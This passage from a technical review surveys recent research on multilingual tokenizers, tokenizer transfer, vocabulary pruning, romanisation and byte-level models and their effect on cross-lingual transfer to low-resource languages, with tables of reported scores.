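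*Defragmenting Language Models* (Mehta, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) found a large mismatch in Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its tokenizer needs about ten times as many tokens for Odia, a language of eastern India, as for the same content in English, although the two texts have similar numbers of characters. Hindi has far more text available than Odia but still needs over four times as many tokens as English. Official support does not guarantee good tokens, because the model supports Odia and Burmese but splits them more finely than Māori, which it does not support.

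Training a model on every language at once takes a great deal of text and computing power, and the languages compete for the model's limited capacity. Supporters of a broad vocabulary argue for adding more languages to the tokenizer before training, when doing so takes few resources. Changing the tokenizer afterwards means repairing a model that already depends on its old tokens.

### A tokenizer for 62 languages

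Abagyan, Salamanca and colleagues (2026) tested this argument directly in *One Tokenizer To Rule Them All*. They sorted languages into a European group, an Asian group, and a Middle Eastern and Indic group. For each group, they trained two models of 3.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, mostly in that group's languages. One model used a regional tokenizer built only from the group's languages, while the other used a broad tokenizer built from 62 languages. Each tokenizer had a vocabulary of 250,000 entries.

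They then trained every model on another 10.5 billion tokens, which also covered languages from outside its group. A judge model compared each model's answers to open-ended requests with rival answers. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which the judge chose the tested model's answer.

| Group | Main languages, regional tokenizer | Main languages, broad tokenizer | Added languages, regional tokenizer | Added languages, broad tokenizer |
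|---|---|---|---|---|
| European | 42.8 | 42.8 | 17.6 | 37.4 |
| Asian | 41.7 | 41.8 | 11.7 | 29.5 |
| Middle Eastern and Indic | 39.7 | 40.2 | 22.8 | 41.8 |

The broad tokenizer raised the win rate in the added languages by 18.9 percentage points on average. The European model with the broad tokenizer also adapted about eight times faster, needing 300 training steps to reach the level that the regional version reached after 2,500.

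The main languages apparently lost nothing, but the figures for the Asian models are unreliable because the paper's summary scores, shown in the table above, conflict with its scores for individual languages. The individual scores for the main Asian languages average 51.3% with the regional tokenizer and 42.3% with the broad one, a loss of nine points. The gain on the added languages is 13.8 points by the individual scores, compared with 17.8 in the summary. For the Middle Eastern and Indic models, the two sets of scores agree.

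Many developers who want to add a language have no access to the original training text. To simulate this, Abagyan and colleagues skipped the extra 10.5 billion tokens and fine-tuned the models only on example requests and answers in the added languages. The broad tokenizer still did better, by 10.2 points in the European group, about 15.5 in the Asian group and 17.8 in the Middle Eastern and Indic group.

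### Where the gain nearly disappears

The added languages in these comparisons include Hindi, Japanese, French and Russian. They were largely new to the models, but none is short of text. The study's best evidence on low-resource languages comes from a smaller test with seven other languages that were in neither the tokenizers nor the initial training: Afrikaans, Armenian, Belarusian, Cantonese, Kazakh, Nepali and Sinhala. But the paper classifies three of these (Afrikaans, Belarusian and Kazakh) as having a moderate amount of text.

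With about 15,000 fine-tuning examples per language, the broad tokenizer's average advantage was only 2.0 points. The largest was 5 points, in Nepali, which uses the same script as Hindi and so could use some of the broad tokenizer's Hindi tokens. The Nepali difference is 3 points in a separate table in the paper (12% against 9%), so differences this small are probably close to the noise. When the researchers added 21,000 Nepali examples, the difference grew to 7 points, because the broad version rose to 15.5% and the regional version did not improve.

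A broad vocabulary mostly helps the languages it covers, so speakers of a language that the developers left out of the tokenizer gain little from the other 62.

### How much of the gain comes from the vocabulary

Both models in each pair had spent 5% of their initial training on the languages that researchers later added. This gave the model with the broad tokenizer a head start, because it could use the text to train tokens made for those languages. When Abagyan and colleagues reduced the share to 1% in the European models, the gain fell from 19.9 to 15.1 points, and with none it fell to 12.8. About two thirds of the gain therefore remained without any planned exposure, although web text usually contains stray passages in other languages. Including the 5% did not harm performance in the main languages, so a developer who expects to add languages has good reason to include such text from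 the start.

The judge model is another possible source of error because it may be less reliable in some languages than in others. Translation scores provide a check that doesn't depend on the judge. BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one, rose by 4.7, 8.0 and 3.3 points for the added languages of the three groups. These gains make it unlikely that judging errors alone explain the result.

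Vocabulary size matters more in practice. In a further experiment, Abagyan and colleagues trained models with vocabularies of 100,000, 175,000 and 250,000 entries, adjusting the other layers to keep the total parameter count constant, and tested reading comprehension in the main languages. The regional tokenizer did better at the two smaller sizes, and the broad one did better only at 250,000. The differences were small, at most about 1.5 points. They did not test adaptation in this experiment, so it remains unknown whether a broad tokenizer with 100,000 entries would still help with new languages.

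A large vocabulary slows a small model down because the model has to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary at each step. Smith, Dakhran and colleagues (2026) found in *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* that going from about 65,000 entries to 256,000 cut the number of tokens a model could write per second on a recent phone by 37%. Smith and colleagues work at Liquid AI, which makes models for phones and laptops, and they prefer to start with a small vocabulary and enlarge it when they need to.

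### Changing the vocabulary of a finished model

A developer can change a model's vocabulary in two ways. Vocabulary replacement swaps the whole tokenizer for another and keeps the embeddings of tokens that occur in both. Vocabulary extension keeps the old tokens and adds new ones. Researchers also call the process tokenizer transfer, especially when they replace the whole tokenizer. Either way, the model gets tokens it has never been trained on, and each needs a starting embedding.

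The simplest choice is random numbers. A better one is the average of the pieces into which the old tokenizer would have split the new token:

$$e_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i$$

where $e_1$ to $e_N$ are the embeddings of the $N$ pieces. Suppose the old tokenizer splits the Swahili word "kitabu" (book) into "kit + abu", and these pieces have the embeddings (1, 4) and (3, 0). The new token "kitabu" then starts at (2, 2). Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

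Other methods estimate a new token's embedding from its meaning. FOCUS averages the embeddings of tokens that both vocabularies contain, with more weight on those that occur in similar contexts to the new token. WECHSEL uses a bilingual dictionary to find old tokens with related meanings. ZeTT trains a second network to predict the embeddings, which takes far more computation.

Abagyan and colleagues tested whether switching to a broad tokenizer later works as well as starting with one. They took the European model that had the regional tokenizer, replaced this with the broad one, and trained the model on the usual 10.5 billion additional tokens. With random starting embeddings, its win rate in the added languages was only about 2%, compared with 17.6% for the model that kept the regional tokenizer and 37.4% for the model that had the broad one from the start. Starting every new token at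 the average of all the embeddings shared by the two vocabularies gave 30.4%, which closed about two thirds of the gap between those two models. In the main languages, the model switched in this way did 2.1 points better than the one that had the broad tokenizer from the start.

This repair was fairly weak because all the new tokens started at the same point. The test shows that prevention works better than a crude repair, but not how it compares with better repair methods.

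### How well the better methods work

*TokAlign++* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) treats the old and new vocabularies as two languages and builds a dictionary between them. It describes each token by the tokens that tend to occur near it, then matches tokens with similar descriptions. Each new token starts with the embedding of its closest match in the old vocabulary. The first half of the retraining adjusts only the embeddings, and the second half adjusts the whole model.

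They tested the method on Pythia, a family of older models trained mainly on English, by replacing its vocabulary of about 50,000 entries with Gemma's, which has 256,000. The table shows the average score of the 2.8-billion-parameter model on six English tests after retraining. GPU hours measure the computing used.

| Starting embeddings | Average score | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no change | 55.0 | none |
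| Random | 35.5 | 195 |
| WECHSEL | 48.1 | 195 |
| FOCUS | 49.5 | 195 |
| ZeTT | 51.8 | 856 |
| TokAlign++ | 53.9 | 39 |

With random embeddings, the model did about as well as guessing. TokAlign++ came within about one point of the original model, using a fifth of the computing that most other methods used. The tests were in English, so they measure how much of its existing ability the model kept after the change.

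Li and colleagues also retrained smaller and larger Pythia models on text in 15 languages for 1,000 steps, or about two billion tokens. With the new vocabulary, the same text took 47.6% fewer tokens on average. The one-billion-parameter model also predicted text better in most languages. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 8.0 to 4.3 in Mongolian and from 3.1 to 2.3 in Telugu, but rose from 13.1 to 14.6 in English. The original model did not receive this multilingual training, so an unknown part of the improvement would have occurred with the old vocabulary too.

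Haltiuk and Smywiński-Pohl (2025), in *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer*, train embeddings for a new tokenizer using the model's attention layers, which combine information from the tokens read so far. Their method runs the original model and a copy with the new tokenizer on the same text, and adjusts the new embeddings until each stretch of text contributes the same information in both. For a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, this required only the first 12 of its 34 layers. The new tokenizer fitted about 50% more Ukrainian text into each token, and training took a few GPU hours. A small gap to the original model usually remained, mostly in tasks that require writing text.

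### Doubling a vocabulary in a model already in use

Smith and colleagues extended the vocabulary of a model with 8.3 billion parameters from about 65,000 entries to 128,000. They resumed byte-pair encoding where the old tokenizer had stopped, using text with more Hindi, Thai, Vietnamese and other languages that the old tokenizer had split into many small pieces. Every new token is therefore made of old ones, so its embedding can start as the average of theirs. They first trained only the new embeddings on 600 billion tokens, then the whole model on 400 billion.

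The table shows accuracy at each stage on Global-MMLU, a knowledge test on which guessing gives 25%.

| Language | Before | Right after the change | New embeddings trained | Whole model trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 32.0 | 26.2 | 33.8 | 39.6 |
| Vietnamese | 35.8 | 25.6 | 38.8 | 47.4 |
| Indonesian | 41.9 | 34.0 | 40.2 | 51.0 |
| Arabic | 51.4 | 32.9 | 50.1 | 53.2 |
| Spanish | 57.5 | 53.8 | 56.6 | 57.2 |

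Replacing the tokenizer immediately hurt performance, but training then reversed the loss. Performance in Hindi, Vietnamese and Indonesian ended well above where it started, while performance in Arabic and Spanish, which the old tokenizer already covered, ended close to where it started. Smith and colleagues did not train a comparison model on the same text with the old tokenizer, so the extra Hindi text may have contributed as much to the Hindi gain as the extra Hindi tokens.

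The gain in speed is easier to attribute to the new tokenizer, which needs 2.4 times fewer tokens for Hindi and 4.0 times fewer for Thai. After allowing for the slower steps, Smith and colleagues estimate that the model writes text in Hindi, Vietnamese, Bengali and Thai 2.2 to 3.7 times as fast. It writes English and computer code up to 9% more slowly.

Two attempts at such a repair failed. In the first, the researchers trained the old embeddings along with the new ones and kept the other layers frozen. The score on a programming test fell to 1.8%, compared with 43.9% when only the new embeddings were trained, and the model began to repeat itself. In the second, they used mostly English text for the final stage, expecting it to preserve the model's general ability. The score on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems in English, fell to 27.0%, compared with 61.8% for the balanced mixture.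 In both cases, standard multiple-choice scores stayed the same or rose, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the damage.

A trillion tokens is ten times what Abagyan and colleagues used to train each of their models from scratch. It is small compared with the 35 trillion tokens on which Liquid AI had already trained this model, and repairing the model took much less compute than starting again would have. But most groups that work on a single small language don't have the resources to train on a trillion tokens.

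### Languages the model hardly knows

Mehta and colleagues offer a cheaper route, which relies on what a model has already learned. When a model reads a word in fragments, its early layers often reassemble the word. "Layla", for example, enters one model as "L + ay + la". The model's representation corresponds to "Lay" in the first layer and to the whole name by the fifth. Their method, FragMend, uses this in four steps:

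1. Run a word through the model and record the representation of each fragment at every layer.
2. Insert each representation into a prompt that leads the model to repeat whatever stands there.
3. If the model writes out the whole word, or a larger part of it than one fragment, add that string to the vocabulary.
4. Convert the representation into a starting embedding for the new token.

An earlier method, Tokens2Words, did this for whole words only. Mehta and colleagues found that starting embeddings made this way beat the usual methods by about 20 points in several languages with non-Latin scripts. For languages in Latin script, simply averaging the embeddings of the pieces worked best. Including parts of words as well as whole words gave two to three times as many new tokens from only 1,000 passages.

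The main benefit was shorter text. In low-resource languages with non-Latin scripts, accuracy was moderately lower than the unmodified model's, which may be acceptable to users who pay by the token. The method did poorly in languages that the model does not officially support, such as Amharic and Scottish Gaelic, probably because the model had not learned enough of their words to reassemble them.

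Haltiuk and Smywiński-Pohl expect a similar limit for their own method, because most of a model's knowledge lies in layers that changing the tokenizer does not alter. A new vocabulary can make it easier to use or extend what the model has learned about a language, but it does not supply that knowledge. This fits the small gains that Abagyan and colleagues found in their seven unfamiliar languages.

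A model's original vocabulary may sometimes be enough for learning a new language. In *Continually Adding New Languages to Multilingual Language Models*, Owodunni and Kumar (2025) taught Galician, Swahili and Urdu to Llama 3.1, which officially supports eight languages, without adding any tokens to its vocabulary. They trained on about 1.2 billion tokens of text per language, which was all the Swahili in their source. They conclude that a model can learn a new language if its vocabulary covers the script, whether or not the language is related to those it already supports. They did not test an extended vocabulary for comparison, so new tokens might have made learning faster.

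Owodunni and Kumar's main difficulty was forgetting, because training the whole model on a new language made it considerably worse in the old ones. They reduced the loss by freezing most of the model and training small additions to the first ten and last two layers, along with the embeddings. Developers who repair an over-specialised model without its original training text face this problem whatever vocabulary they choose.

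### Pruning a broad vocabulary after training

If a broad vocabulary is useful during training but slow on a phone, a developer could remove most of it before release. Liyanage and Yvon tested how much of its vocabulary a model can lose. Their method, AdaptBPE, starts with the first 15,000 merges of the model's own tokenizer. Using a sample of text in the target language, it replaces the least used token with the most useful one from the rest of the original list. It repeats this until no exchange reduces the number of tokens needed to encode the sample. All the remaining tokens already have trained embeddings, so the model needs no retraining.

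They fine-tuned the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which has a vocabulary of about 128,000 entries, to sort English texts into seven topics. They then tested it in other languages, in which it had seen no examples of the task. The table shows percentage accuracy with the full vocabulary and with one pruned for each language before fine-tuning. Random guessing gives about 14%.

| Language | Full vocabulary | 15,000 merges |
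|---|---|---|
| English | 54.9 | 45.3 |
| French | 52.0 | 48.8 |
| German | 48.1 | 47.5 |
| Occitan | 32.1 | 31.2 |
| Swahili | 25.2 | 25.4 |
| Tamil | 23.9 | 23.5 |
| Manipuri | 16.3 | 16.3 |

Liyanage and Yvon conclude that transfer is robust to pruning. The German and Occitan results support this well. The Manipuri results do not, because the model scored barely above chance before pruning, and the Swahili and Tamil scores could fall only about ten points before reaching chance. The English score fell the most, which suggests that rare words help the model recognise a topic if it has learned them.

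Performance with a reduced vocabulary depends heavily on which tokens are kept. In translation from English to Occitan, Llama scored 27.0 BLEU with the full vocabulary and 26.3 with the 15,000 merges that AdaptBPE chose. When Liyanage and Yvon kept the first 15,000 merges instead, it scored 19.0.

The useful tokens for small languages often come late in the merge list. In the tokenizer of BLOOM, an older multilingual model with about 250,000 entries, the method never went past merge 18,678 for English, but it reached 84,037 for Swahili, 115,565 for Occitan and 180,908 for Manipuri. A vocabulary that stopped at 65,000 would have left out the tokens beyond that point. This gives some support for starting with a broad vocabulary, since removing tokens after training is much easier than adding them.

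### Why broad vocabularies did harm in the 54-tokenizer study

These results seem to conflict with those of Meister and colleagues, whose broadest tokenizers made prediction worse in 183 languages that their models had not learned. The most important of several differences between the studies is probably that Meister and colleagues tested their models without further training.

Tokens for new languages should harm a model without such training, and other experiments show that they do. Liquid AI's model became less accurate in Hindi when it received its new tokens, and it recovered only with training. When Li and colleagues replaced the vocabulary of the smaller Pythia model, its average perplexity rose from 7.0 to 78, then fell to 5.7 after 1,000 steps. The same tokens can still help later. After adaptation, the broad tokenizer gave a gain of 12.8 points to the European models whose planned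 training data included no text in the added languages.

It is unclear why those models did far better than the model whose new tokens were given random embeddings after training, since they too began adaptation with tokens they had hardly ever seen. Replacing the tokenizer also lowered that model's win rate in its main languages, to 15.4 points below the model that had the broad tokenizer from the start, so some of the damage was probably general. Another possible reason is that a language model learns at every training step to give a low probability to tokens that do not come next. This adjusts the output embeddings even of tokens that never occur, but random embeddings added later have not been adjusted in this way.

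Vocabulary size may also explain some of the conflict. Abagyan and colleagues divided 250,000 entries among 62 languages, an average of about 4,000 each. Meister and colleagues had about 128,000 entries, and their broadest tokenizers drew on a much larger pool of languages. When Abagyan and colleagues used 175,000 entries, they found that a broad tokenizer slightly lowered scores in the main languages. This is consistent with the small increases in prediction error that Meister and colleagues found in most comparisons for the languages their models had learned.

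The difference in measures seems less important. Meister and colleagues measured prediction, while Abagyan and colleagues measured the quality of answers, and one can change without the other. But in the Pythia experiments prediction also recovered once training included the new languages, so the broad tokenizers might well have done better on a test of prediction after adaptation.

A developer who will release a model once, for a fixed set of languages, therefore has little reason to add tokens for other languages. The case for a broad vocabulary is much stronger if the model is large enough for 250,000 entries and someone will later train it on the languages those entries cover. For a language with only a few thousand examples, the evidence that a broad vocabulary helps is still weak, and finding more text would probably help more than either kind of tokenizer.

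## Whether different writing systems block transfer

Hindi and Urdu provide a natural test of whether transfer needs shared tokens. In everyday speech they are so similar that people often treat them as one language, but Hindi uses the Devanagari script and Urdu a form of the Arabic script, so their texts share almost no tokens. If transfer depends on shared tokens, it should be weak between the two and improve when both are written in the same script. If shared layers are enough, the script should hardly matter.

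Comparing existing languages can't settle the question, because those with unusual scripts often have little text as well. Meister and colleagues could not separate the two effects in their 31 languages. Experimenters therefore rewrite the same text in a shared script. Most choose Latin letters (romanisation) or phonetic notation, which has a symbol for each speech sound. *Exploring Cross-Lingual Knowledge Transfer via Transliteration-Based MLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) instead fine-tuned models on Chakma, the first language of about a million people, rewritten in the script of Bangla, a related and much larger language.

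### Eight languages in three notations

Zhang, Jencks and colleagues (2026), in *One Form to Transfer Them All*, trained decoders on four pairs of languages: English and Spanish, Russian and Polish, Hindi and Urdu, and Tamil and Malayalam. Each model learned all eight languages from the same 21.7 billion words, written in native script, phonetic notation or Latin letters. Each vocabulary had 100,000 entries. The models had 467 million, 709 million or 1.03 billion parameters, most of them in the embeddings.

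The main tests were XNLI and MASSIVE. In MASSIVE, a model works out what a user wants from a voice assistant. The table shows average scores, out of 100, after fine-tuning on all eight languages. The XNLI averages for the two smaller sizes leave out Polish.

| Test | Model size | Native script | Phonetic notation | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | Small | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.6 |
| XNLI | Medium | 74.9 | 75.8 | 77.2 |
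| XNLI | Large | 79.7 | 81.2 | 81.6 |
| MASSIVE | Small | 69.8 | 72.6 | 75.5 |
| MASSIVE | Medium | 79.4 | 79.8 | 80.1 |
| MASSIVE | Large | 82.9 | 84.5 | 84.9 |

The next table shows the largest models' scores on four languages that were not in the initial training. Arabic and French share a script with some of the eight training languages, while Bengali and Greek do not. The first four columns of scores are for models fine-tuned on examples in the language tested, and the last two are for models that had no task examples in that language.

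| Language | XNLI, native | XNLI, Latin | MASSIVE, native | MASSIVE, Latin | MASSIVE zero-shot, native | MASSIVE zero-shot, Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 65.6 | 71.3 | 57.5 | 64.7 | 15.7 | 13.3 |
| Bengali | 66.2 | 75.6 | 59.2 | 70.1 | 3.6 | 31.2 |
| Greek | 68.4 | 72.7 | 61.5 | 71.3 | 11.6 | 19.3 |
| French | 72.3 | 78.3 | 67.5 | 75.6 | 36.1 | 44.4 |

Romanisation did better than native script on average in all of these tests. Bengali gained most, which makes sense because it is related to Hindi and its script was new to the models. Arabic was the exception in the zero-shot test, where native script also did better at the medium size.

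Zhang and colleagues conclude that the advantage of romanisation grows with model size, but only some of their results support this. The average advantage rose from 1.6 to 6.3 points for unseen languages on XNLI, and from 5.9 to 10.3 on zero-shot MASSIVE. On the eight training languages, however, it was smaller in the largest models than in the smallest ones, so it is hard to predict the advantage in models many times larger.

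Romanisation also helped less without fine-tuning. When Zhang and colleagues had the largest models choose between two endings or explanations, it raised scores by about four points in English, Spanish and Russian. It did not raise them in Hindi and lowered them by two points in Tamil, where a common script should have helped more.

Phonetic notation usually beat native script but did badly in French, with a zero-shot MASSIVE score of 21.5. One reason may be that it hides similarities in spelling, such as "nation", which is spelled the same in English and French but pronounced very differently. Zhang and colleagues also suspect errors in the software that converts spelling to sounds.

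### Why the gains did not follow the overlap

Romanisation raised the overlap between Russian and Polish, and between Tamil and Malayalam, to about the level of English and Spanish. It raised the overlap between Hindi and Urdu much less, probably because Urdu writing usually omits short vowels. A letter-by-letter conversion of the word for "book" gives something like "kitaab" from Hindi but "ktab" from Urdu. Hindi and Urdu overlapped most when written in phonetic notation.

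But the largest models scored higher in Hindi and Urdu with romanised text than with phonetic notation. Spanish scores were also higher with phonetic notation than with native script, even though Spanish then shared fewer tokens with English. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat token overlap as only one of several ways that transfer can occur.

Allocation is probably another factor. When each language is written in its native script, the 100,000 entries have to cover six scripts, and Hindi, Tamil and Malayalam need about three times as many tokens as they do in Latin letters. Romanisation lets all eight languages use one set of Latin tokens, so it changes both allocation and overlap. This could explain why French gained six points on XNLI, even though it already shared a script with English and Spanish.

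Some of the extra length may come from an avoidable flaw. Before merging, many tokenizers split text into words with a rule that keeps letters together. Older versions of this rule do not count the vowel signs of Indian scripts as letters, so they break words at these signs, and no merge can cross the break. In *BPE Stays on SCRIPT* (2025), a Hindi tokenizer produced 0.48 tokens per character under an older rule and 0.24 under a newer one, while Russian and Arabic hardly changed. According to *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026), a small edit to the rule fixes the problem. The three languages whose text was inflated in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues all use such signs. If their tokenizer followed an older rule, they compared romanisation with a weaker baseline than they should have.

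The scores on the eight training languages are also weak evidence about transfer between them, because the models were fine-tuned on all eight. In a smaller experiment that tests transfer better, Zhang and colleagues trained separate models on each pair of languages and measured transfer from one to the other. Each score is the best across both directions and several training settings, so the results overstate how well every notation transfers.

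| Pair | XNLI, native | XNLI, phonetic | XNLI, Latin | MASSIVE, native | MASSIVE, phonetic | MASSIVE, Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish | 85 | 81 | 86 | 59 | 33 | 58 |
| Russian–Polish | 35 | 40 | 43 | 49 | 48 | 61 |
| Tamil–Malayalam | 68 | 68 | 71 | 21 | 50 | 57 |
| Hindi–Urdu | 34 | 64 | 51 | 3 | 40 | 4 |

Transfer between Hindi and Urdu followed token overlap: it was close to guessing in native script and best in phonetic notation. The native-script result resembles the failure Kallini and colleagues saw when they removed all shared tokens from their decoders. The Tamil–Malayalam score of 68 on XNLI doesn't fit this pattern, since those two languages also share almost no tokens in native script. Shared tokens evidently help some pairs a great deal but aren't strictly necessary. In a model of eight languages, the overlap within one pair may matter less because each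 language can also connect to the others.

### Romanising too late

Romanising only the fine-tuning data would avoid training a new model, but it lowered scores when Zhang and colleagues tried it with their largest native-script model. The model's average on the eight training languages fell from 79.7 to 70.4 on XNLI and from 82.9 to 64.0 on MASSIVE.

The likely reason is that the model learned Hindi through Devanagari tokens. Romanised Hindi consists of Latin tokens, whose embeddings the model learned from text in languages such as English and Spanish, so it can no longer use much of what it knows about Hindi. It is unclear why the XNLI score for Polish fell by 26 points, since Polish already uses Latin letters and loses only its accents.

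Romanisation is less likely to harm a model that never learned the original script. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-2, an older model trained on English, and romanisation raised the average MASSIVE score of the largest version they used from 45.0 to 60.9. Earlier studies that recommended romanised fine-tuning also started from models with little knowledge of the scripts involved. Most current models cover many scripts, so romanised fine-tuning is now more likely to do harm.

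### A cipher that shares letters but not words

Romanisation gives languages common characters, common tokens and similar spellings for similar sounds. In *Happiness is Sharing a Vocabulary*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2025) used a cipher to separate these factors. They romanised each language's text, then shifted every letter along the alphabet by a fixed number of places, which differed for each language. If Hindi shifts by one place and Urdu by two, "kitab" becomes "ljubc" in Hindi and "mkvcd" in Urdu. The two languages still use the same 26 letters, but their related words no longer look alike.

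They trained 16 encoders from scratch, one for each combination of four notations and four groups of eight languages. They then fine-tuned each model on labelled examples in other languages. The table shows scores in languages absent from the initial training, averaged over the four groups.

| Task | Native script | Cipher | Phonetic notation | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names | 67.5 | 71.6 | 71.5 | 73.8 |
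| Parts of speech | 79.1 | 88.5 | 88.1 | 89.3 |
| Inference (XNLI) | 57.6 | 60.9 | 61.0 | 62.3 |

Latin letters did best in 11 of the 12 combinations of task and language group. But the cipher alone gave about two thirds of the gain for names, seven tenths for inference and nine tenths for parts of speech. The cipher can't link related words, and Jung and colleagues attribute most of its benefit to removing "unknown" markers. Most of this benefit, like the large Urdu gain from clustered vocabularies, should not recur in a current model, whose tokenizer can fall back on bytes.

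An older test on Amharic, which has its own script, supports this. In *Unknown Script*, Tufa, Markov and Vossen (2024) fine-tuned existing models on 1,750 Amharic sentences per task. The multilingual model mBERT scored 0.23 on part-of-speech tagging in the original script and 0.84 in Latin letters. RoBERTa, an English model whose tokenizer builds tokens from bytes, scored 0.82 and 0.86 respectively. A character-based model did badly in both scripts, so small units are not enough by themselves.

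The rest of the gain from romanisation, beyond what the cipher gives, is more relevant to the debate about shared tokens. Jung and colleagues found that scores were higher in languages that shared more long tokens with a training language, and lower in those that shared more short ones. They suggest that the meaning of a long token varies less from word to word than that of a short one. This fits the earlier finding that tokens with similar meanings help most. However, a language that shares many long tokens with a training language is also likely to be closely related to it, which would help in other ways.

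### Bytes are shared but their meanings are not

A byte-level model uses the 256 possible bytes as its tokens, so every language shares the same small vocabulary and no character is unknown. If shared tokens were enough for transfer, different writing systems would not block it in such a model.

The difficulty comes from how computers store text. The standard encoding, UTF-8, uses one to three bytes for most letters, depending on the script. The table shows the bytes that encode letters for a "k" sound, with each byte written as two hexadecimal digits.

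| Language | Letter | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| English | k | 6B |
| Russian | к | D0 BA |
| Urdu | ک | DA A9 |
| Hindi | क | E0 A4 95 |
| Bengali | ক | E0 A6 95 |

The Hindi and Urdu letters have no byte in common. The Hindi and Bengali letters share two, because Unicode arranges several Indian scripts in parallel. But one of the shared bytes, 95, is also the second byte of the Russian capital "Е", a vowel, so it means little on its own. The first byte is even less informative. *The Right Byte First* (Kim, 2026) points out that only four of its bits help to identify a three-byte character, and many different Devanagari signs begin with the same byte. A model has to learn how bytes combine into characters in each script before it can connect words across scripts.

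Byte-level models help low-resource languages that resemble a language the model knows. In *From Bytes to Ideas*, Videau, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2025) trained two models of about eight billion parameters almost entirely on English text. One used an ordinary tokenizer, while the other read bytes and grouped them into words inside the network. In translation into English from 23 languages, all in Latin script, the byte-level model had an average BLEU score of 24.6, compared with 20.9 for the tokenizer model. It scored 35.5 on Occitan, up from 28.0 with the tokenizer, and 21.8 on Ligurian, a regional language of Italy, up from 16.5.

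The advantage of bytes did not extend to other scripts in a knowledge test where guessing scores 25%. French rose from 37.3% to 40.7% and Swahili from 28.8% to 29.9%, but Hindi, Bengali and Arabic changed by at most half a point, scoring 27% to 30%. These scores are close to guessing, so neither model had learned much in those languages. Bytes did not create transfer where there was almost no text to learn from, but the test did not measure their effect with more text.

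*What Transfers Across Cuneiform?* (2026) provides a more direct comparison, using the byte-level model ByT5 on three ancient languages. On parts of speech, ByT5 scored 0.67 for Sumerian in Latin letters and 0.42 in cuneiform signs. The scores for Akkadian were 0.57 and 0.33, while those for Elamite hardly differed. Many cuneiform signs have several readings, and scholars choose one when they romanise a text. The romanised text therefore contains some of their knowledge, which may explain part of the gap.

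Changing the byte codes can reduce the computation a byte-level model needs. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Universal Byte-Level Encoding*, store three-byte characters in two units, which shortens text by 29–33% in the 39 tested languages that mostly use such characters. However, this doesn't give a Hindi word and its Urdu equivalent similar codes. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026) describes a larger change, MYTE, which assigns short codes to meaningful parts of words. MYTE shortened text in all 99 languages tested, by nearly 70% in Burmese. It also raised ByT5's score on a multilingual question-answering test from 73.2 to 75.3.

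### What romanisation loses

Romanisation can erase distinctions that the original script makes. Without tone marks, the Chinese words for "mother", "horse" and "scold" all become "ma". Tone marks separate those three, but the words for "is", "matter" and "city" all remain "shì". The common romaniser Uroman also removes accents from languages already in Latin script, so Spanish "está" (is) becomes "esta" (this).

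Ebing, Keller and Glavaš (2026), in *One Script Instead of Hundreds?*, measured how romanisation affects performance in six languages with plenty of text. They trained encoders from scratch on native or romanised text and tested them on five tasks in the same language. In Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Vietnamese, the differences were no larger than the variation between fine-tuning runs. The Chinese score fell from 78.4 to 74.1 with Uroman and to 76.3 with a romaniser that keeps more distinctions. Japanese scores also fell by a few points.

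Most of the damage was in tasks that label individual words. In tasks that classify whole sentences, the context usually resolved the ambiguity. Ebing and colleagues also trained models on all six languages together and found no sign that the additional overlap did harm. For alphabets and Indian scripts, then, the loss of information seems to matter little, at least in models of this size (149 million parameters).

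Romanisation is harder to use for generating text than for classifying it, because most users want the answer in their own script. The romanised models of Zhang and colleagues also did better on summarisation, but the comparison used reference summaries in Latin letters and left out conversion back to native script. Converting "esta" back to Spanish requires guessing from context whether the word was "esta" or "está", and many existing conversion tools handle only one language. A reversible code, such as the one in *Enhancing Cross-Lingual Transfer through Reversible Transliteration* (2025), avoids the guessing, but it helps transfer only if related words still look alike. Speech recognition systems that produce Latin letters also need to convert their output to native script.

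### How much of the barrier is a vocabulary problem

In older models, most of the barrier was probably a vocabulary problem, since the tokenizer could not represent the characters at all. Byte fallback has solved that. Long token sequences are also a vocabulary problem, and developers can shorten them with better splitting rules or more vocabulary entries, without changing the script. No one has yet compared a romanised model with a native-script model whose tokenizer cuts the text about equally finely. Until someone does, the gains that Zhang and colleagues report are an upper estimate of what a common script adds.

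Adding vocabulary entries does not link words written in different scripts, so a thousand extra Devanagari tokens for Hindi would not connect it with Urdu. The two-language models suggest that the lack of such links can matter a great deal, although the evidence comes from small decoders and one especially close pair. Von Rad and colleagues found that adding English made prediction slightly worse in Arabic and Chinese, even with a tokenizer built for just two languages, but those languages differ from English in much more than script. *ATLAS* reports average transfer scores of -0.23 for pairs with a common script and -0.39 for pairs without one. Script may not explain all of that gap either, because languages that share a script are more often related.

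Romanising text from the start of training therefore looks most promising for a low-resource language when a related language with more training data uses another script. If a language has no such relative, romanising it would probably help little once the tokenizer can represent its characters efficiently.

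## How far transfer grows as more languages are added

Training a model on additional languages can help a low-resource language at first, but the gains level off as more are added and often turn into losses. The first languages added supply grammar, word meanings and facts that the model can't learn from the small amount of text in the low-resource language. Later additions mostly repeat what the model has already learned, and they tend to be less closely related. Each language also takes up some of the model's parameters and vocabulary. Researchers use the term "curse of multilinguality" for the decline in a fixed-size model's performance in each language as more languages are added.

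This loss can have several causes, which call for different remedies. The model may be too small, or it may be trained on too little text in each language because a fixed training budget is split among more languages. The vocabulary may have too few entries per language, or the added languages may have too little in common with the language that has little training data. The first experiments changed several of these conditions at once.

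### The curve from 7 to 100 languages

The term comes from *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019), the paper that introduced XLM-R. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues trained BERT-type models with the same design on Wikipedia text in 7, 15, 30, 60 or 100 languages. They then compared the models on the inference test XNLI in the seven languages they had all been trained on.

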